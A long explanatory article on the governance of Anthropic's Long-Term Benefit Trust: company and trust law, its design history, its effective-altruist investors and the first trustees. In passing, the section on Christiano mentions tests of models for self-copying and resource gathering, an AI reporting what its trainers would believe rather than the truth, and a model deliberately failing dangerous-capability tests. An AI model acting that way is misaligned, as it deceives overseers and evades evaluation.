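# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: the AI safety and effective-altruist figures behind it, and the power it holds

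## What the trust is and where it sits in Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of up to five people that elects a majority of the board of directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Its members, called trustees, are not directors, and the trust is designed so that they have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, announced the trust in 2023, and kept it when the company's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026.

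Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leadership on how to get the most good out of advanced AI while limiting the risks. They can ignore the advice, so the trust's hard power lies in choosing directors. How much influence this gives the trust depends on what directors can do and whom they answer to, which is mostly a matter of ordinary company law.

### An ordinary Delaware company

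Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, like most large American companies. In such a company, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which manages the business or directs the people who do. The board normally hires the chief executive and can fire them, and the chief executive and other senior managers hire everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause", so they don't need to allege misconduct.

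Stockholders can also sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of care and loyalty that directors owe to the company and its stockholders. Companies often pay directors partly in stock, so that a director's wealth moves with the share price. When Anthropic announced the trust, it pointed out that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Legal scholars have long argued over whether directors may put other people's interests first. Anthropic did not address that question, reasoning that the incentives push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests either way.

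Delaware law also lets a company depart from one vote per share. The company's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state, may give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors of their own. Only that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. Investors can use this right to put a director on the board, and Anthropic created a seat of this kind for its later investors when it set up the trust. The trust's power over the board rests on the same provision, and the new element is that a trust holds the stock instead of investors.

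### What the public benefit form adds, and what it leaves out

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states both this purpose and the directors' duty to balance the three interests.

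The PBC form matters in practice when money and mission conflict. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, on Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of a PBC could also have weighed the public's interest.

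Balancing is an obligation on paper, but in practice it works more like a permission because the test is easy to meet. A director's decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could pass whether it gave the public benefit a great deal of weight or very little. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director "interested" in such a decision unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation, so a director with a large holding of Anthropic shares can still count as disinterested when weighing profit against safety.

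The public cannot elect or remove directors, and in general it cannot sue them over the balancing duty. The PBC provisions create no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct might harm them. Someone injured by a product may have a claim under other laws, but only over the injury. Only stockholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

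The amount of stock needed to bring a stockholder suit changed when Anthropic went public. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion shortly before the offering. At that valuation, 2% is about $30 billion, which few holders could reach, and the listing cut the threshold by a factor of about 15,000. With $2 million in shares, a stockholder who cares about AI safety can now meet it, and so can a hedge fund that thinks the mission gets too much weight. Both would still have to meet the other conditions for a suit and then get past the forgiving test.

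The reporting rules are also light. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit, with objectives, standards, facts and an assessment of its success. But the board sets the objectives and standards, and the company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The experts the Associated Press interviewed had a similar complaint about Anthropic's filing, which gave the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

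Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that being a public benefit corporation legally allows its directors to weigh the public interest, but does not make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's. The trust was its attempt to provide that accountability.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Under traditional common law, a trust without an identifiable beneficiary was invalid unless it was charitable. Delaware has made an exception by statute for purpose trusts, which pursue a declared aim and need not benefit anyone in particular. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, lists some of their uses: keeping a car collection together, maintaining a cryogenically preserved animal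 and, increasingly, looking after the long-term direction of a business.

The LTBT belongs to that last group. Its main property is a special stock in Anthropic, and its purpose mirrors the company's own. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of those it affects. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the design, so they write as insiders, but their account is also one of the most detailed public descriptions of how the trust works. Besides the trustees who vote, they mention an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow functions that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

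A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to their task, so someone else has to. For a charity, that is often a state attorney general. Under Delaware's purpose trust statute, it is an "enforcer", whom the trust's terms may appoint; if they don't, a court can. Under the amended wording, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a person with only "a general public interest" in the purpose has no right to ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The amendments date from August 2025, but the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* applies them to trusts "whenever created", including Anthropic's.

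As of 2023, according to Morley and colleagues, the trust's terms gave the right of enforcement to Anthropic, the company the trust supervises, and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. This is strange for a body meant to represent people outside the company. The public cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the mission, and it has no evident way to sue the trustees for neglecting it either. Public-spirited stockholders might use the right to push the trustees to be firmer, but investors who thought the trustees too zealous could just as easily use it to restrain them.

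Morley and colleagues did not give the size of the stake or the length of the holding period. Those details are in the trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' duties and the rules for choosing and removing them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous loops (2026) noted that neither this agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, was public. At that date, outsiders had to rely on descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers to learn the trust's exact terms.

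### From the trustees to the models

The trustees together hold Anthropic's Class T stock, which by October 2026 was a single share. It pays nothing and carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, but it gives them the right to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Stockholders choose the remaining directors by ordinary vote, in which a special share belonging to the seven co-founders outweighs everyone else's shares.

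KSL reported that the trust's majority of board seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which lets it skip some of the exchange's usual requirements, such as a fully independent nominating committee. But the trustees do not run the company, and Class T directors do not have to follow their instructions. These directors owe the same duties as any other director and have to persuade colleagues to win a vote. In 2023 Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of daily business and ordinary commercial strategy.

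The board in turn oversees the executives, who run the teams that train, test and sell the models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board.

The last step, from the board to the models, is the hardest to trace in the public record. Delaware's default rule puts the whole business under the board's direction, so the directors could presumably forbid the release of a model. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. By contrast, under a memorandum between Anthropic's rival OpenAI and California's attorney general, a safety committee in the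 nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The trustees' formal power is therefore over who sits on the board. A trustee who believed that a forthcoming model was too dangerous to sell could not use the Class T share to block it. The trustees could press the directors they had elected to step in, and replace them if they refused. The new directors could then overrule the chief executive or appoint another one. This is a serious threat to a company that drifts from its mission over the years, but a much weaker one to a release planned for next week, unless the directors and executives already expect the trustees to act and adjust their own decisions accordingly.

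### The safety community and effective altruism

The trust works by choosing people, so its effect depends on who does the choosing. Many of the people around it at the start came from two overlapping groups, the AI safety community and effective altruism (EA). The safety community consists of researchers, organisations and funders who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has its own charities, funders and career networks. It first focused largely on global poverty, but many of its members came to see advanced AI as one of the most important problems, and donors close to the movement paid for much of the early research on AI safety.

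A few of their institutions recur in the trust's history:

- GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, mostly in global health. Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, is a former managing director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the news site TechCrunch.
- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of GiveWell and became one of the largest funders of AI safety work, mainly with the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
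- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups. For years it was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several EA organisations.
- The Alignment Research Center is a small nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, founded it.

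The trust's history raises two questions. The first is how far AI safety and effective-altruist networks created it: whether their members came up with the idea, supplied the trustees and shaped the trust's view of the risks, and how much of that influence lasted as the trustees changed. The second is whether the trust can make Anthropic give up money for its mission. There is usually no evidence on this, since Anthropic holds that safety and commercial success usually go together, and the trust's agreement with a profitable decision doesn't show whether it has real power. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

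## Who designed the trust, and why

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. In the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

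Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits that company to developing powerful AI safely, according to a May 2024 Time article on Anthropic's structure. OpenAI had a strong written mission, but he did not trust its leaders to carry it out. That may be why Anthropic's design relies much more on choosing directors than on written promises.

### A committee in 2021, a trust in 2023

Anthropic dates the trust to the company's beginnings in early 2021. According to a footnote in its 2023 announcement, the documents for its Series A, the company's first large investment round, included an earlier version called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the two years in between to rework the legal structure, "red-team" it (have people look for ways it could fail or be abused) and look for trustees. In May 2023, at the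 close of its $450 million Series C round, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock, and it described the arrangement publicly that September.

There is little evidence for the committee. Anthropic has not published the Series A agreements, and Anthropic's (2021) announcement of the round listed investors and research plans but did not mention a committee. Time wrote that the founders decided in 2023 to set up the separate body, which would date the idea two years later than Anthropic claims.

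Other evidence fits the earlier date. Time also interviewed Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised Anthropic during "the earliest stages" of setting up its governance. In 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 employees, Daniela Amodei said the company was working on governance, among other things. Time probably dated the trust from its legal creation, while Anthropic dated it from its first draft. But outsiders can't tell how closely the committee resembled the trust, because they don't know how many directors it would have elected, who would have sat on it, or how easily investors could have abolished it.

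In the meantime, the public knew mainly that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which the Amodeis discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022.

### The people on record as designers

Anthropic credits the design to its leadership, with help from two groups of outsiders. The first was John Morley of Yale Law School and lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini, including David Berger and Amy Simmerman. The second was Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. Feldman had earlier proposed the idea behind Facebook's Oversight Board, another attempt to have outsiders check a technology company. Anthropic has not said which founder came up with the trust or argued for which part of it.

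The outside criticism was less independent than "red-teaming" might suggest. Anthropic thanks the same people for designing the structure and for looking for its weaknesses. Wilson Sonsini still represented Anthropic in 2026, when the firm's lawyers appeared on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. The advice may still have been good, and lawyers who know a structure well may be the best people to find its weaknesses. But there is no public account of what they found, and no sign that anyone who didn't have Anthropic as a client reviewed the design before Anthropic adopted it.

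Every outside adviser Anthropic names is a lawyer or governance specialist. The safety community's influence came through the founders, who belonged to it. Their team's earlier research included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the safety community and that many also came from effective altruism.

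It is harder to establish whether members of that community outside the company also advised on the trust. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that he helped to design the trust. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of him as an affiliate, describes him as working on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on safeguards for more capable models.

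Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of his who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 as the director representing the Series A investors. A Delaware board normally has to approve a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it, so if Muehlhauser had joined by May of that year, he would have had a vote on creating the Class T stock. That would not by itself mean he helped design the trust.

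There is also no public evidence that the early investors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn proposed the committee or helped turn it into the trust, though both had access to the company. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was a board observer who could attend meetings but not vote, according to a New York Times report reproduced in part on LessWrong (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety work, led the Series A. Lead investors usually negotiate a round's terms, so he very likely knew about the committee and accepted it.

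### The early money and its votes

Tallinn's round raised $124 million. The investors included Moskovitz; James McClave, a hedge fund investor and effective-altruist donor; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder concerned with long-term risks. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the only investor Anthropic named from outside safety or effective-altruist circles. Anthropic said "others" also invested but did not name them.

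The Series B, in April 2022, was much larger, at $580 million, and came from a narrower group. The lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the best-known effective-altruist donors. His associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, and McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Every investor Anthropic named in this round had some tie to effective altruism or AI safety.

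Anthropic did not publish the size of each investment, but FTX's balance sheet, which became public when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, listed $500 million in Anthropic. If all of that went into the Series B, it made up about 86% of the round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that the Series B stock this money bought carries no voting rights. The largest early backer from effective-altruist circles therefore could not elect directors, and neither could whoever bought his shares after the bankruptcy. Holders of the much smaller Series A could elect one director, and Muehlhauser held that seat. Under the 2023 design, the right to fill it was to pass to the trust. The early safety-minded investors were thus giving up their director to a body that owned no ordinary shares, and their seat would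 be one of the three in the trust's eventual majority.

Their share of the funding soon shrank. By May 2024, according to Time, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. That was about ten times as much as in the first two rounds. Israel said that these two companies did not own voting shares either. Anthropic has continued to raise large sums without giving investors votes. Its 2026 prospectus describes a class of non-voting stock, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

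### The reasons for the design

Anthropic's case for adding a trust to its public benefit corporation begins with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who have no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public can't. Anthropic argued that the usual rules of corporate governance serve the public less well as externalities grow, and that AI may produce larger ones than any earlier technology while the law is still catching up. Dario Amodei gave Time the examples of models that act autonomously, threats to national security, and unfamiliar kinds of economic disruption.

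Israel called the public benefit form "a flexibility, not a mandate", and the trust was supposed to give directors a reason to use that flexibility. He said the founders had in mind decisions such as when to release a model. A lab earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but testing a model for longer before release makes its researchers more confident that it is safe. Anthropic did not want the extra revenue to push it into launching a model it was unsure about.

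Externalities are a good argument for outside control of AI companies, but a weaker one for this trust, because a body whose first members the company chose is an odd representative of the public. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, wrote in The Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to step in. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic had done a good job on its structure but that no corporate structure was adequate for governing advanced AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said in 2023 that he was also sceptical of corporate governance, because companies' incentives, including Anthropic's, were "horrendously warped", and that the commitments that mattered had to come from governments.

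The rule that trustees own no equity follows from the same reasoning. If they held shares, they would gain from the decisions they were supposed to make the board consider more carefully. Anthropic described the result as "a different kind of stockholder", one that has a stockholder's power over directors but no stake in the share price.

But Anthropic's 2023 description applied the equity rule only to the trustees, not to the directors they elect. Time concluded that these directors would face incentives similar to other directors', since they owe the same duties. Yet a Class T director with a modest shareholding who depends on the trustees for the seat has quite different incentives from a co-founder with a fortune in stock, even though both owe the same legal duties. How different depends on how much stock the Class T directors own and how willing the trustees are to replace them.

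Anthropic was less explicit about why the trustees should choose directors rather than make decisions themselves. It thought directors who answered to the trust and had its advice would make better decisions. If making money and pursuing the mission are usually compatible, as Anthropic believed, giving the trust a veto might have slowed the company down for little benefit. In its announcement, Anthropic did not argue against a veto reserved for emergencies.

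The founders also did not take the opposite approach of binding the company in advance. A clause in OpenAI's charter, which Amodei championed, promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. Anthropic made no such promise, and Clark said he was not interested in making many commitments like that. Relying on people's judgment lets a company respond to situations nobody foresaw, but it leaves outsiders with fewer promises to hold the company to.

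The limits on the trustees proved commercially useful. In November 2023, two months after the announcement, OpenAI's board fired Altman and had to take him back five days later. Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. One reason he gave was that even the directors the trust elects owe duties to the stockholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits.

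Israel's answer seems too strong legally, since a board majority elected by the trust could fire Amodei and cite the public interest as a reason. The crisis came too late to have shaped the trust's design, but Israel's answer shows that when investors were worried, Anthropic played down how drastically the trust's directors could act.

Anthropic gave two reasons for letting the trust's power grow in stages, from choosing one director to choosing a majority of the board. It regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes, which is also why it let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also thought that a young company works best when few parties are involved in its decisions, and that checks matter more as the company's effects on the world grow.

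The second reason depends on a company's early decisions mattering less than its later ones, which is doubtful for a lab that was choosing its products, cloud suppliers and main backers. In May 2024 the trust still elected only one of the five directors, and by then Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion.

### The case for competing, and its cost

Morley and colleagues report that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and in business. They reason that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to experiment on them. Few organisations can build such models, and those that can may not share them, so a safety-focused lab has to build its own. This requires a great deal of money from investors and customers. In July 2023 Time described a leaked funding document in which Anthropic planned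 to raise as much as $5 billion in two years and expected its next major model to cost $1 billion to develop.

Anthropic also hoped to change how its rivals behaved, through what it calls a "race to the top". Amodei argued that no lab wants to look like the reckless one, so a visibly careful competitor puts pressure on the others to do more. As an example, he said OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking up interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, after Anthropic had led the way. Clark added that policymakers respond to dangers they can see in an existing system, and that a lab at the frontier can show them those dangers.

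Amodei's example suggests that labs copy each other's safety research. But publishing interpretability papers costs a company little compared with holding back a profitable model, and a rival might copy the research and keep its release schedule. A strong second-placed lab can also give the leader a reason to hurry, even if it never tries to overtake.

Colson told Time that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier. He expected that when it ran short of money, the board would consider partnering with a big technology company or accepting some other damaging condition, because the company might otherwise collapse.

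A board could reach that decision even if no director were greedy. Suppose a rival releases a better model while Anthropic's researchers want three more months to test theirs. By waiting, the company might lose customers, then revenue, then the computing power it needs to study the next generation of models. Someone who cares only about safety and accepts the founders' argument would then have a reason to release early. Trustees without shares wouldn't profit from an early release, but they could still be persuaded by this argument because it appeals to the mission they are there to defend.

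Financial independence could still help, because trustees who gain nothing from a release are better placed than stockholders to notice when "we must stay competitive" has become an excuse. But to act on this, they would need to know roughly how far Anthropic could fall behind before its safety work suffered, and the 2023 announcement did not include such a limit.

By the time of the public offering, some early supporters thought the company had gone too far. Moskovitz said that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down. According to Jacobine's extract, the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to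 get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson replied with the founders' original argument that the company was trying to show it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

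## The first five trustees and their networks

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it named five trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Anthropic said its board had chosen them after a year of searching and interviewing, looking for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits and where the technology was heading.

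According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Both accounts can be true, because two of the four directors in mid-2023, Dario and Daniela Amodei, ran the company. The other two were Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led Anthropic's Series C. Anthropic did not say who suggested the names, how many people it interviewed or whether anyone turned it down.

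Anthropic chose the first five trustees, as whoever sets up such a body usually does, so they owed their seats to the people they were supposed to oversee. Anthropic's main protection against this was financial. It says the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service.

That rule does not cover friendships, careers or the funding of a trustee's own institution, and the trustees had many such links. All five had some tie to GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, both of which Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, helped to found.

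These ties are of different kinds. A trustee with AI safety expertise has worked on the risks and may notice flaws in an argument that a model is safe. A trustee who has worked at an EA institution will know the movement's concerns about AI and many of the people who hold them, but may have worked there on budgets or malaria rather than AI. The head of a charity recommended by GiveWell, an EA evaluator, need not share the movement's views on AI, because GiveWell judges charities by their results.

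### Jason Matheny

Matheny was president and chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for the American government. He had previously directed IARPA, which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. As a programme manager there, he ran the forecasting tournament that made the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" famous. He had also worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

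Matheny's interest in catastrophic risk long predated the AI boom. He had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which helped turn human extinction into an academic subject. In a 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argued that even a small reduction in the risk could justify spending a lot of money, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. This reasoning became central to the part of effective altruism focused on AI risk.

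In 2019 he became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers on subjects such as advanced chips and China's AI research. Almost all of CSET's early budget came from Open Philanthropy, which funded its launch with a $55 million grant. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That was a small part of RAND's income.

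Matheny's expertise in AI risk was mostly that of a security official. He was well placed to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or how a government might respond to a dangerous model. He had overseen technical research but was not a machine learning researcher.

### Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah

Bahl was the chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity that gives deworming tablets to schoolchildren and supplies chlorine to make drinking water safe. GiveWell recommended its deworming programme to donors for years, and Open Philanthropy had given the charity more than $100 million by 2023. Before leading Evidence Action, Bahl worked on markets for medicines at Results for Development, a nonprofit in Washington.

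Her record includes at least one decision similar to those a trustee might have to make. Evidence Action ran No Lean Season, a programme that offered poor families in rural Bangladesh money to send someone to the city for work between harvests. Early trials were promising, and GiveWell made it a top charity. Then a larger trial found that the programme had not increased migration or income, and problems came up with a local partner. Evidence Action asked GiveWell to withdraw the recommendation and closed the programme in 2019. The decision had nothing to do with AI, but few organisations give up a source of money because of disappointing study results.

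Shah, who chaired the trust, was the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps governments obtain cheaper medicines and run better health programmes. Earlier he co-founded IDinsight, which runs surveys and trials for governments and charities. GiveWell once hired IDinsight to ask people in Ghana and Kenya how they weighed saving a life against extra income, so that GiveWell's rankings would not depend only on its own staff's values. Shah then was a managing director of GiveWell for about two and a half years.

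So he was more of an EA insider than Bahl. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's links to the movement, notes that he had spoken at several EA Global conferences but lists Bahl only as the head of a long-term GiveWell grantee. Neither had a public record of work on AI before joining the trust, and they came from the field Anthropic called social enterprise.

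### Paul Christiano

Christiano was the only one of the five who had spent his career on technical AI safety. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leading OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He is best known for helping to work out how to train a model towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind let people set a simulated robot's goal by watching pairs of short clips of it and picking the better one. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised with the predictions as its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Researchers later applied the method to text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a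 standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, were co-authors of the paper.

Christiano spent much of the next few years on a weakness in the method. The method teaches a model to produce what people approve of, and people approve of bad work if they can't see what is wrong with it. This gets worse as models take on tasks that are too hard for people to check. In 2018 Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving proposed making two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who would miss a flaw alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. A photograph in the TIME article shows the three men writing equations on a whiteboard at OpenAI in July 2017.

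At ARC, Christiano worked on a related problem. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know that the picture is false, but trainers who rely on the same camera will reward it for answering that the diamond is safe. Christiano wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knew instead of what its trainers would believe. ARC had not found one that worked in every case when he joined the trust.

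ARC also had a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. In early 2023 it examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could copy themselves to new computers and gather resources without human help. The team later became METR, a separate nonprofit. When Christiano joined the trust, he therefore knew more about Anthropic's models than most outsiders, and his organisation had a working relationship with the company.

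According to the forum post, Christiano, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky had also lived in the same group house when Christiano and Amodei were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy in some form since 2012, and he was married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI there. Karnofsky had advised ARC.

### Zach Robinson

Effective Ventures appointed Robinson interim chief executive of its US charity in January 2023 to deal with the crisis caused by FTX's collapse. The two Effective Ventures charities housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. These projects had separate brands and leaders but were not separate legal entities, so the legal and financial problems fell on the charities as a whole. The boards became much more involved in day-to-day operations, and each charity appointed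 an interim chief executive to take over that work. Two board members with ties to FTX's foundation, William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, stayed out of decisions about FTX.

Zachary Robinson came from Open Philanthropy, where he had been chief of staff. According to his Centre for Effective Altruism staff profile, he managed communications and grantmaking teams there and found new causes in global health and wellbeing for the funder to support. Earlier, he had worked at a startup and as a consultant at Bain. He became the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive in February 2024, while still a trustee.

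No other trustee held as senior a post in the effective-altruism movement as Robinson. His published biographies list jobs in management, communications and global health, but don't mention AI research. He had recently helped run a charity whose largest donors had turned out to be a danger to it, which is useful experience on a body that oversees a fast-growing company. In 2023 the FTX bankruptcy estate both owned a large block of Anthropic stock and was seeking money back from the charities he was helping to run.

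### Who could judge a safety claim

| Trustee | AI safety expertise | Work in EA institutions | Charity backed by EA evaluators | Able to judge a technical safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Yes, in policy and security | Former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had close EA links | No, but Open Philanthropy funded CSET and some work at RAND | In part |
| Kanika Bahl | None known | None known | Yes, Evidence Action | No |
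| Neil Buddy Shah | None known | Former managing director of GiveWell | In part: GiveWell has funded some Clinton Health Access Initiative programmes | No |
| Paul Christiano | Yes, in technical research | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | No, ARC is a research group | Yes |
| Zach Robinson | None known | Head of Effective Ventures US, former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy | No, he ran an institution of the movement | No |

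If Anthropic's researchers had told the trustees that a new model was safe to release because it had failed a series of tests on making biological weapons, Christiano would have known to ask how hard the testers had tried to draw out the ability, and whether the model could have recognised the tests and done badly on purpose. The other four could have learned to ask these questions, but all except Matheny, who had spent years supervising technical programmes, would have struggled to tell whether a confident answer was a good one.

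Anthropic could answer that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and that people who have run large charities are good at this because they have hired and dismissed senior staff and dealt with their own boards. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic quoted Shah's view that they had "helped build the LTBT from the ground up", though people usually praise departing colleagues. But trustees also have to notice when a director is failing, and skill in hiring doesn't help them much if the director is accepting weak safety evidence.

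Christiano and Matheny were the first trustees to leave. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Their departures left three trustees for a time, none with a background in AI. By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five still serving (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

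### A small pool or a closed circle

Anthropic's defenders can say that it needed people who took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and that in 2022 most of them knew each other. The trustees would gain nothing from the share price and could not count on public pressure to keep them alert, so they had to care about the problem already. Christiano clearly did, and a company that wanted only compliant overseers would probably not have picked him. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. That October, as a trustee, he wrote that policies like Anthropic's were a good step, but that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could do much better by enforcing a long global pause in frontier development.

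The shortage of candidates also makes the funding ties look less suspicious. Open Philanthropy funded so much of the early work on AI risk that it would have been hard to find an expert with no connection to it. A link between Matheny or Christiano and Open Philanthropy may show little more than that they worked in the field.

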